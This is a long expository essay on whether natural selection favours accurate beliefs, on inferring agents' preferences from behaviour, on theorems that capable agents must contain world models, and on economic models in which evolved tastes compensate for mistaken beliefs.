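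Learning how common predators are, by contrast, can lead the mismatched animal to make mistakes. Suppose it learns over hundreds of days that a predator is present one day in ten. If its desires stay the same, it now calculates the expected value of foraging as 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 3.6 = +2.84, and it forages when it should hide. To avoid this, its dislike of an attack would have to depend on how common predators were. A false belief is therefore more likely to last if it is inborn and experience doesn't change it.

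This also limits what an argument from decision theory can show about selection. In reply to Stich, the philosopher Barry Loewer argues that true beliefs have instrumental value and that, other things being equal, it is rational to seek them. The mismatched animal gets more of what it wants once it learns the true risk, but its expected fitness falls from 0 to −0.2. True beliefs help agents achieve their goals, which raises fitness only if those goals are close enough to fitness.

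### Using the same belief for a second goal

Suppose the clearing also contains a pool. Drinking there changes fitness by −20 if a predator is nearby and by +4 if not. The accurate animal calculates 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 4 = +1.6 and drinks. The mismatched animal still believes there is a 50% chance of a predator. If its desires about drinking match fitness, it calculates 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 4 = −8 and doesn't drink. The false belief was harmless when it served only one goal, but it lowers the animal's expected fitness now that it also guides drinking.

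A second adjustment would solve the problem. If the mismatched animal valued drinking at −4 with a predator present and +7.2 without one, it would also reach +1.6. The same rule works for both goals if the animal counts every outcome at a fifth of its proper value when a predator is present and at 1.8 times its proper value when there is none. If selection could produce this rule, it would not have to produce a separate correction for every goal.

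The rule fails once the animal can choose between places with different risks. Suppose there is also a meadow that predators never visit, with poorer food worth 0.7 units of fitness. After hearing birdsong, the accurate animal prefers the clearing, because 0.84 is more than 0.7. The mismatched animal values the meadow's food at 1.8 × 0.7 = 1.26, which is more than the 1.07 it expects from the clearing, so it goes to the meadow. To make the right choice, it would have to value food in the meadow according to whether there was a predator in the clearing. Such desires are mathematically possible, but it is hard to see how they would evolve.

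Goals that an animal acquires during its lifetime are even harder to correct in this way. Selection could not have adjusted them in advance, but the animal will use its existing beliefs to pursue them.

### What an observer can infer from choices

People who try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour face the same ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's rationality and biases. They assume the observer already knows the agent's environment and complete policy, so watching it for longer would add nothing.

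"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner produces the policy whatever the reward function is. So without some assumption about how an agent plans, we can't infer anything about what it wants from its behaviour. The paper also applies an earlier result to an assistant that tries to help the agent. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best achievable, is at least half of the worst possible regret.

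A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They identify three explanations that are very simple but unhelpful:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed policy regardless.
- The agent wants to take exactly the actions it takes, and its planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
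- The agent wants to avoid exactly the actions it takes, and its planner picks whichever action has the lowest immediate reward.

Any planner and reward function that fit the policy together give a way to compute it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of these three pairs consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so its complexity is close to the minimum. The argument assumes a programming language in which those extra lines are short, as they would be in most ordinary languages.

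Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish an agent's goals from their opposites. If a planner that maximises a reward function explains someone's behaviour, a planner that minimises the reversed reward function explains it equally well and takes only slightly more code. Paul is close to an example, since he wants a tiger to eat him but reliably does what prevents it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the unhelpful ones. In support, they argue that an adequate account of human bias needs a lot of detail, that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person, and that thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple method.

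Their result limits what an observer can infer, but it doesn't show that selection allows every combination they describe. Their planner can be any function, including one with an unrelated rule for each goal, so watching an agent perform many tasks need not help the observer. A real brain, however, has to develop from a limited number of genes, and it uses many of the same parts for different tasks. An observer who can examine the brain also has evidence that behaviour alone does not provide. A short description of an agent's behaviour may not correspond to a brain that is easy to evolve.

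Observers can partly separate beliefs from desires by adding assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. In one example, an agent looking for somewhere to eat on a small grid takes a long route to a vegetarian café. It may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt it, or it may have wanted noodles without knowing that the noodle shop was closed. If the model assumes that the agent strongly believed the noodle shop was open, the route suggests that it likes noodles a lot, but without that belief the route is not evidence either way.

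In another example, an agent chose doughnuts on two occasions and the café on one. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because it allowed for the agent giving in to temptation. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Human volunteers also explained agents' choices by temptation and false beliefs. This suggests that the model's assumptions resemble people's, but does not show that they are correct.

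More recent work separates goals from beliefs by asking people to compare short sequences of events. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), a robot on a grid is looking for treasure, and a person who wants the robot to reach it quickly chooses between two partial routes. Someone who believes the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge may prefer a move to the left, even if it leads to a dead end. An observer who ignored this false belief might conclude that the person wanted the robot to go left.

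Marklund and Van Roy's model gives each partial route a score:

score = sum of the rewards along the route + V(final position).

V is the reward that the person expects after the route ends, so it depends on their beliefs about what will happen next. The rewards along the route express their goals. If two routes end at the same position, V is the same for both, and a choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way. Comparing such routes therefore makes it possible to separate those rewards from V.

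They prove that the reward function recovered from such choices matches the person's real preferences, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The proof assumes that a reward function can express the person's preferences over complete futures, and that the person compares partial routes by imagining how each would continue. The person must use the same picture of the future for every route, and in that picture the effect of the starting position must eventually fade.

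The same approach would identify the mismatched animal. If both animals were offered a package of one guaranteed predator attack and two guaranteed safe meals, the accurate animal would value it at −20 + 2 + 2 = −16 and refuse, while the mismatched animal would value it at −4 + 3.6 + 3.6 = +3.2 and accept. Wild animals don't receive such offers, but choosing between a risky clearing and a safe meadow tests them in a similar way.

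### What reuse does to the objection

Plantinga's objection is correct when a belief guides only a single decision, such as when to run from tigers, because selection on that behaviour can't ensure that the belief is true. The objection weakens as an animal uses the belief for more goals, so selection should favour accuracy most strongly in beliefs that serve many goals, such as those about distance, location and the behaviour of other animals. False beliefs should last longest where they affect few decisions or where experience can't correct them.

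Accurate beliefs, in turn, restrict desires. The payoffs are −20 for an attack and +2 for a safe meal, so an animal that knows the true risk must dislike an attack ten times as much as it likes a safe meal if it is to choose correctly at every level of risk. With any other ratio, it will choose wrongly between hiding and foraging at some levels of risk. The mismatched animal's ratio of about 1.1 to 1 works only in combination with its false belief.

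Reuse thus supports part of the case for joint selection, because it explains how selection on behaviour can restrict both beliefs and desires even though any single action is ambiguous. But it weakens another part, because it restricts them by making compensation harder to sustain, and it favours accurate world models that could serve almost any goal.

How far this applies depends on how much agents reuse their beliefs for different goals. An animal that avoids predators with one specialised system and finds water with another can have a different error in each. Theorems about agents with many goals, and simulations of perception under changing goals, address the effect of reuse under more exact conditions.

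## Theorems on the world models that capable agents must have

An error in a belief is more likely to harm an animal that uses the belief for many goals. Several theorems formalize versions of this idea. Each shows how much information about the world an agent's behaviour must contain if the agent performs well at some set of tasks.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A regulator, such as a thermostat, acts on a system to keep an outcome steady. The title seems to mean that nothing can control its surroundings well without a model of them.

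Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, explain that it is about a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator must have a deterministic policy, which means it always takes the same action in the same situation. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed mapping from situations to actions as a model of the system.

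But the pairing may assign the same action to every situation. Suppose a lamp switches itself on at odd times, and a button always turns it off. A regulator that presses the button at every step keeps the room dark and perfectly predictable. Nobody could learn from its behaviour when or how often the lamp comes on. A deterministic policy is therefore poor evidence of a world model, and a better theorem would need tasks in which a constant response fails.

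In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks took nearly the opposite view to Conant and Ashby, arguing that agents can behave intelligently without internal models by reacting directly to the world. A theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent could not become good at a wide range of tasks this way.

### Agents that can achieve many goals

The environment has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses one of at least two actions. The probability P of each possible next state is fixed and depends only on the current state and the action. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is any approximation of these transition probabilities with bounded error.

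Goals consist of sub-goals, each a set of states or actions that the agent must reach immediately, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can require several sub-goals in a fixed order, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in that sequence. A goal can also allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in set steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

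The agent receives a goal and acts. For every goal up to depth n, its failure rate, δ, limits how far its probability of success can fall below the best possible agent's. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, but they make no assumptions about how the agent learned or how it works inside, and they do not require it to be rational.

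### Reading probabilities off choices

The proof describes a procedure for extracting the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an animal can shake a branch, and each shake drops a fruit with probability 0.3. An observer who does not know this number gives the animal a goal it can meet in two ways. It can step left and then get a fruit from at most k of its next ten shakes, or step right and then get a fruit from more than k. The animal has unlimited time to return to the branch between shakes, so its chance of success depends only on how often fruit falls.

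The observer repeats the question with different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k fruits (left) | Chance of more than k fruits (right) | Perfect agent | Agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right | Either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left | Either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left | Left |

A perfect agent starts stepping left when k reaches 3. Dividing 3 by the ten shakes gives the correct estimate, 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It might start stepping left when k reaches 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. The observer only needs to see the agent's first step, not whether any fruit falls.

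An animal that always stepped left would do badly when k was small, and one that always stepped right would do badly when k was large. An animal that does well for every k must therefore behave differently depending on how often fruit falls. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

### How accurate the model must be

Ten shakes correspond to a depth of 21, because each shake adds two sub-goals and the first step adds one. For any depth above 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

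|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The table gives the largest error this allows when the true probability is 0.5.

| Failure rate | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| δ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent at goals of depth 1,001 has the same error bound as a perfect agent at depth 101. The bound is loose for very good agents. A perfect agent's switching point differs from the average number of successes by at most one, so at depth 101, which allows 50 attempts, the error is at most 1/50 = 0.02.

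The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, a perfect agent at depth 101 can have an error of up to 0.014, which is larger than the probability. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may not need to learn about unlikely transitions. But in nature, a rare event such as a hawk attack can matter more than a common one. The failure rate measures how often an agent misses its goal but not how much harm each miss does, so the theorem may understate how accurate selection makes beliefs about rare dangers.

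### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is useless at a depth of 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no better method exists for agents with only immediate goals. They show that even when an agent achieves every goal about the next state as well as possible, its policy places no limit on any single transition probability.

Suppose an animal always shakes a branch and never kicks the trunk when it wants fruit to fall at once. Shaking must work at least as often as kicking, but it might work nine times in ten, one time in a hundred, or exactly as often as kicking. The animal needs to know which action is at least as good as the other, and an observer can learn only this comparison from its choice.

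The actual probabilities matter when an agent plans several steps ahead, because it has to compare different sequences of events. For example, an animal deciding between one shake of a fragile branch and three shakes of a sturdy one cannot rely on a ranking of single actions.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If fruit falls with probability 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). A perfect agent's choices therefore show that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

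They generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in a given state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities at the smallest and largest goal depths they tried.

| Experience | Depth 10 | Depth 600 |
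|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth and with every amount of experience, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked, and its average error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. Much of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps allow about 100 tries of each, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries has a standard error of 0.04.

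These agents built an explicit model from their experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model without access to the agent's internals. It is not evidence that agents trained without an explicit model would form one.

### Average performance

Doing well at every goal is a very demanding standard. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low regret on average and allows the agent to choose partly at random. Average performance is closer to what evolution and training select for, because the number of offspring an animal has, or the reward a program gets, usually depends on how well it does over many tasks.

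Nayebi treats each choice as a bet. Suppose one alternative succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the worse one with probability w has a regret, as a share of the best achievable success, of

w × (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75w.

If an agent's regret on such bets is 0.075, it picks the worse alternative a tenth of the time. If the two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, it can pick the worse one every time and have a regret of only about 0.04. Low regret therefore requires an agent to get clear-cut bets right, but errors add little regret when the two probabilities are nearly equal.

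Applied to goals like the one about shaking branches, the argument limits the average error over all transitions. The limit depends on how clear-cut a bet must be to count. With one reasonable choice, an agent that faces goals with N attempts and has an average regret of r has an average error of at most about

1.73/√N + 1.5r,

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The part that comes from regret does not shrink as goals get longer. With an average regret of 0.02, it stays at 0.03. An agent could therefore be badly wrong about a few transitions and right about the rest, so selection on average performance leaves room for some mistaken beliefs.

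*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices but still requires the agent to do well at every goal. The proof for such agents requires a failure rate below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between two opposite alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success, so it could meet a limit of 0.5 without working out which alternative is more likely to succeed. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker than for deterministic agents. For a perfect agent at depth 101 and a true probability of 0.5, the largest error allowed rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

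Cifuentes also shows that the model can be recovered from a deterministic agent that is good only at simple goals. Each of these goals offers just two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures.

### When the agent cannot see everything

Real animals see only part of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent with such a partial view would have to learn, and the two later papers give different answers.

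Cifuentes proves that the probabilities of the hidden world are still recoverable, but he admits that the result is counterintuitive. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The agent can wander at random, since it has no deadline and will eventually take the right action in the right state often enough. It only has to think about its first decision, when it commits to one of the alternatives, and it may even achieve its goal without knowing it.

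The result depends on stating goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every hidden state looked the same to the agent, it could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. His version is therefore weak evidence about animals, which have limited time and pursue goals they can usually recognise.

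Nayebi instead asks what an agent must remember to predict its own observations. Suppose an animal is looking at an empty clearing, and on some days it saw a hawk land nearby a minute earlier. A hawk will soon appear with probability 0.8 after a sighting and 0.2 otherwise. If the animal's memory does not separate the two cases, it must bet the same way in both. Betting that a hawk will appear gives a regret of 0 after a sighting and 0.75 without one, for an average of 0.375 if the cases are equally common. Random betting does no better. An animal with lower average regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

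An observer cannot recover an animal's full probability from bets of this kind, even perfect ones, because the animal would make the same bet whether it put the chance of a hawk at 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that the observer can recover it by offering a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, the typical error is at most 0.05 with no regret and can be as high as 0.15 with an average regret of 0.01.

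### Which distinctions a task requires

Nayebi concludes that what an agent's world model must contain depends on the agent's tasks. If nothing the agent has to do depends on the difference between two situations, no theorem can show that the agent must distinguish them.

The value equivalence principle in reinforcement learning rests on the same reasoning. Under this principle, a model needs to be right only where an error would change the value of a plan. Suppose a tree provides a fig with probability 0.7 and a plum with probability 0.3, but an animal's model has these reversed. If both fruits are worth 2 units of fitness, the animal still correctly values a visit to the tree at 2. But if figs are worth 3 units and plums 1, the difference between the fruits matters, and the animal values a visit at 1.6 when it is worth 2.4.

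Nayebi applies the idea to agents whose tasks change with circumstances. If an agent should make opposite bets after the same observation in dry and wet seasons, it needs a memory that tracks the season to achieve low regret. He compares the function of such lasting internal variables to that of emotions, which influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about what the agent feels.

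He also proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tasks will draw the same distinctions, though they may encode them differently. The proof assumes that neither agent's memory contains any distinction the tasks don't need. Evolved and trained agents may not meet that condition, since an unnecessary distinction can persist if it does little harm. Even then, the proof implies that they would share the distinctions that affect clear-cut bets.

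### Agents with a single goal

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain how planning and imagination arose in nature. An animal that risks death may have to solve a navigation problem on its first attempt, and reliable success at many such problems would require a world model. This is possible, but the goals in the proof require an animal to bet on how many times something will happen over many attempts. They are not much like escaping a predator or finding water.

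Harwood, Faustino and Altair also find this class of goals unnatural. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) covers their study of an agent that maximises a single reward, which is closer to how evolution and much of reinforcement learning work. They ask how much an observer would learn about the world from being told the agent's optimal policy.

If the world has n states and the agent can take m actions in each, an optimal policy for one reward contains exactly n × log₂ m bits of information about the world. (Here n counts states instead of sub-goals.) With 20 states and five actions, that is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. A full description of that world needs 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy contains only a small part of it.

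The proof relies on symmetry. The agent can choose any of five actions in each of the 20 states in this example, so there are 5²⁰ policies. Swapping the effects of actions turns a world where one policy is optimal into a world where another is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of possible worlds, and learning which one is optimal rules out all but 1/5²⁰ of those worlds. The calculation assumes that the observer initially has no reason to expect one action to work better than another, that the agent sees the full state, and that its policy is optimal.

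The best policy carries the same amount of information about the world for any reward that varies between states, but which facts it reveals depends on the reward. The best policy for finding fruit reveals which actions lead to fruit, while the best policy for finding water reveals which lead to water. So when agents have a single goal, that goal strongly affects which facts selection builds into their behaviour.

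### Knowledge of causes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in the world must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

Adapting to changes in the world takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging one. Suppose flowers and bees always appear together in a forest. An animal can use either as a sign of the other without knowing whether the flowers attract the bees or the bees cause the flowers to open. But if a disease kills the bees, the animal can predict whether the flowers will still open only if it knows which causes which. Richens and colleagues point out that when two things occur at the same time, transition probabilities generally do not determine which causes which.

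The probabilities describe the effects of the agent's own actions, as long as choosing an action in the model corresponds to intervening in the world. Nayebi shows that they still do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a light comes on half the time whether or not an animal presses a lever. A hidden coin toss alone might decide whether the light comes on, or pressing the lever might reverse the toss's effect. If the animal did not press and the light came on, pressing would have made no difference in the first case but would have kept the light off in the second. The animal could achieve any goal equally well without knowing which case it was in.

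### From a policy to beliefs

All of these methods recover a model using only the agent's policy. They show that the agent's behaviour contains information about the world, but not that the agent believes it.

Suppose an animal's desires made up for its false beliefs so well that it behaved on every goal like an animal with accurate beliefs. The procedure would recover the same true probabilities from both animals, but in the first, only its beliefs and desires together would encode those probabilities. The theorems therefore do not rule out false beliefs that an agent's desires compensate for.

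Richens and colleagues also consider an alternative assumption, that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model rather than in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate, which comes closer to measuring the agent's beliefs.

If both assumptions hold, the agent's belief must be close to the true probability, because the same estimate is close to each of them. For a perfect agent at depth 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of each, so the belief can be wrong by at most 0.14. But the second assumption requires the agent to pursue exactly the goal it receives, which an agent whose desires made up for its false beliefs would not do. The argument from competence to accurate beliefs therefore works only if something else has already ruled out such compensation.

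The agent also need not use the model that an observer recovers. In principle, an agent could contain a table listing the best action for every goal and history. An observer could extract the transition probabilities from the table, but the agent would only look up actions, without predicting anything. Such a table would be far too large for any animal, and researchers have found signs of planning inside some trained networks. These are reasons to think that capable agents use their models, but they don't come from the theorems. Richens and colleagues say that their result does not show how an agent uses its model or what the agent knows.

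### Goals supplied from outside

In each theorem the researcher chooses the goal or reward and asks what the agent's behaviour reveals about the world. Richens and colleagues compare this with the more familiar problems of planning, which finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the goal from a policy and a model. Their own procedure finds the model from a policy and a goal. An observer who knows only the policy again faces the ambiguity between beliefs and desires.

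The theorems therefore support only one direction of joint selection, from goals to world models. They do not show that an accurate model makes an agent more likely to have one goal than another. If anything, they suggest that it does not, because Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined goal. The more goals an agent must be able to achieve, the less its model depends on any particular one.

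## Evolutionary models in which preferences correct mistaken beliefs

The theorems about capable agents assume a goal and derive what the agent must know. Several economists have studied the reverse case, in which an agent forms beliefs in a faulty way and selection shapes what it wants. Their models let us calculate how well a preference can make up for a mistaken belief and how long the combination will last.

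### A taste for the act itself

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want food and sex for their own sake rather than only as means to having descendants. They answer that wanting only descendants would be best for an agent that understood the world perfectly, but an agent with faulty beliefs does better if it also wants some of the means for their own sake.

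In the model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Its probability of success, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce, is p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from one situation to another, and the agent gets only a signal about each, s_p and s_q. It turns signals into estimates with a rule φ, which gives higher estimates for higher signals. The crucial restriction is that the agent must use the same rule for both signals, even if one is much more reliable than the other.

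The agent values success at 1 and failure at 0. It also gets utility y from the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore accepts if

φ(s_p) + y > φ(s_q).

Mutations produce agents with different values of y, and those whose taste gives them the highest probability of success come to dominate the population.

Let δ be the agent's estimate of how much accepting improves its chances, φ(s_p) − φ(s_q), and let Δ be the true improvement, p − q. The agent is indifferent when δ = −y. Samuelson and Swinkels prove in their Proposition 1 that the best taste satisfies

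E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0.

Accepting and rejecting must be equally good on average across the situations in which the agent is indifferent. If accepting were better, a slightly stronger taste would raise the agent's success by leading it to accept in those situations. A slightly weaker taste would help if rejecting were better. The proof assumes that the average true improvement never falls as the agent's estimate rises.

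The best taste thus corrects the agent's error in close cases, which may differ from its average error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the agent estimates an improvement of δ, the true improvement averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. If its typical estimate is 0.4, the agent is too optimistic, because the true improvement in such cases averages 0.3. Yet the best taste is y = 0.2, which makes it accept more often. When it estimates −0.2, accepting and rejecting are equally good on average, but without the taste it would reject. Its excessive optimism about good options does no harm, because it would accept them even with accurate estimates.

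The taste should be stronger when the agent's estimates contain less information. If the true improvement averaged 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best taste would be 1, enough to make the agent accept the option however bad it looked. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking. A person is unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

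### How much a taste can recover

In one of their examples, the probability p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The probability q is always 1/3, but the agent doesn't know this. Its signal about q is a random number between 0 and 1 that contains no information about q. The agent treats each signal as the true probability, so φ(s) = s.

For a given p, the agent accepts whenever the useless signal is below p + y. This has probability p + y, or 1 if p + y is more than 1. Its overall probability of success is therefore

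W(y) = 1/3 + ∫₀¹ (p − 1/3) × min(p + y, 1) dp.

With no taste, this is 1/3 + ∫₀¹ (p² − p/3) dp = 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6 = 0.500. For any taste between 0 and 1, the integral simplifies to

W(y) = 1/2 + y(1 − y)²/6,

which is highest at y = 1/3. An agent that knew q would accept exactly when p was above 1/3, and its success would be 1/9 + ∫ p dp from 1/3 to 1, which is 5/9.

| Agent | Probability of success |
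|---|---|
| No taste (y = 0) | 0.500 |
| y = 1/6 | 0.519 |
| y = 1/3 (best) | 0.525 |
| y = 2/3 | 0.512 |
| y = 1 (always accepts) | 0.500 |
| Knows that q is 1/3, no taste | 0.556 |

The best taste recovers four ninths of what the agent loses through ignorance. It must be stronger than 1/6, the average amount by which the agent overestimates its chances from rejecting, because close decisions are not typical. The agent is indifferent only when p is low enough for the useless signal to match it.

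### Why selection does not supply better beliefs

No single rule for reading both signals would improve the agent's success without a taste. Under any rule that gives higher estimates for higher signals, an agent without a taste accepts whenever s_p is above s_q, so its success stays at 0.500. It could do better only by treating the signals differently, trusting s_p and ignoring s_q.

Samuelson and Swinkels assume that evolution can't provide a separate rule for every kind of information. They argue that a taste is much easier to evolve than the knowledge it replaces. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the connection between carrots and health. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A would require far more changes to the brain. Learning by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births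 would take too long to be useful. They admit that a single rule for all information is unrealistic, but defend it as a simple way to represent how coarsely brains process information compared with the variety of situations they face.

If selection could adjust the rule and the taste together, they would come to fit each other, and when beliefs serve only one decision, this can make the beliefs less accurate. In the example, the ideal rule would give almost the same estimate for every signal above 1/3. A very slight taste for accepting would then be enough to decide all the near-ties, so the agent would accept almost every option with p above 1/3. Its success would approach 0.549, compared with 0.525 for the best taste under the original rule and 0.500 for any rule without a taste. But it would barely distinguish an option that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds nine times in ten.

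Learning from experience can sometimes replace an inborn preference. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp full of poisonous snakes, where one crossing in a thousand is fatal and the others give no sign of danger, with a poisonous mushroom that kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but someone who wrongly thinks it is safe will probably fall ill and stop eating it, while someone who makes the same mistake about the swamp will get no warning before the fatal bite. Selection should therefore produce a stronger inborn fear of snakes than of mushrooms, and the fear of snakes should persist even when a person believes a particular swamp is safe.

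### Tastes that depend on what is in view

A single taste often has to guide choices in different situations, and the agent's beliefs are more reliable in some than in others. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example of a steak, a hunter can judge fairly well how dangerous today's hunt will be, but has more trouble judging whether they need the food, since a famine may follow many years of plenty. A strong liking for steak would send the hunter on hunts they rightly consider dangerous, while a weak liking would let them pass up steak already in front of them.

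The solution is a moderate liking for eating steak, plus discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten. In one numerical example, the best push towards accepting is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak at hand. A liking of 1/8 produces the first, and adding a discomfort of 1/4 produces the second. The discomfort is what people call temptation, and on this account it is useful because it overrides the agent's beliefs where they are least reliable. In another example, however, the best taste is zero in the situation where the agent has worse information, because its errors happen to cancel in the close cases.

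### When a taste supplies missing information

A taste can sometimes make up for missing knowledge completely. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of information. An animal can observe local facts, such as where food is today, while its tastes reflect facts that held throughout its evolutionary history, such as the high energy content of fatty food. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable taste leads the animal to the same choice it would make if it had both kinds of information. The main conditions are that fitness has diminishing returns to each action, that better circumstances make more of every action worthwhile, and that different actions do not undermine one another.

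Suppose an animal chooses how much effort x to spend on a food of quality σ, and its fitness is σx − x²/2. The best effort then equals the best estimate of σ. Let s be the evolutionary evidence about quality and t the local evidence, and let the best estimate be (s + t)/3 from both and t/2 from local evidence alone. Rayo and Robson's formula gives a taste of sx/2 − x²/4. If the animal adds this taste to the fitness it expects from local evidence, it chooses the best effort given all the evidence, for every value of t. For example, if s and t are both 3, the animal makes an effort of 1.5 without the taste and 2 with it.

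It can do this because it varies with the amount of effort, whereas the taste in Samuelson and Swinkels's model is a single number. The animal also draws correct conclusions from the local evidence it has, so it is ignorant rather than misled. If it learned the evolutionary evidence as well, it would count that evidence twice and make an effort of 2.33. Even a perfect correction works only for the gap in knowledge that it evolved to fill.

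### Tastes that correct for random errors

Errors with no consistent direction can also make a biased taste worthwhile. In Mohlin and Rigos (2024), *Preferences as Heuristics*, an agent chooses whether to act and sometimes makes mistakes, though less often when more is at stake. A taste for acting reduces errors of omission (failing to act when it should) but increases errors of commission (acting when it shouldn't). The best taste balances the losses from the two kinds of error.

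Suppose acting is better than not acting by 1 unit in 80% of situations and worse by 1 unit in the rest. Let the probability of acting be 1/(1 + e^−(x + κ)), a standard formula for noisy choice, where x is the true difference between acting and not acting and κ is the taste for acting.

| | No taste | Best taste (κ = 1.82) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts when acting is better | 73% | 94% |
| Acts when acting is worse | 27% | 69% |
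| Average gain from acting when it does | 0.53 | 0.62 |

An agent that made no mistakes would gain 0.80 on average and would need no taste. The noisy agent's best taste is larger than the stakes in any single decision, so it is a very misleading measure of how much acting is worth.

Mohlin and Rigos prove that if good outcomes from acting become more likely relative to bad ones, the best taste for acting never becomes weaker. The result doesn't depend on the exact formula for noisy choice. They interpret it mainly as a theory of culture. For instance, it predicts that people will dislike lying more in societies where others are more likely to detect lies. Tastes would then differ between societies even if people everywhere were equally good at evaluating their options.

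### Second-best adaptations

In the models so far, some limit on knowledge or judgement keeps selection from removing the original error. *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection* (Waldman 1994) showed that sexual inheritance can also preserve errors. Selection can then hold a population at a second-best adaptation, where each of two traits is the best match for the other but a different pair would do better. Waldman suggested that this may explain why people's errors are so often systematic.

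Consider again an animal that exaggerates danger but cares too little about injury. The fitness values in this table are invented.

| | Accurate belief about danger | Exaggerated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Full dislike of injury | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Weak dislike of injury | 0.80 | 0.98 |

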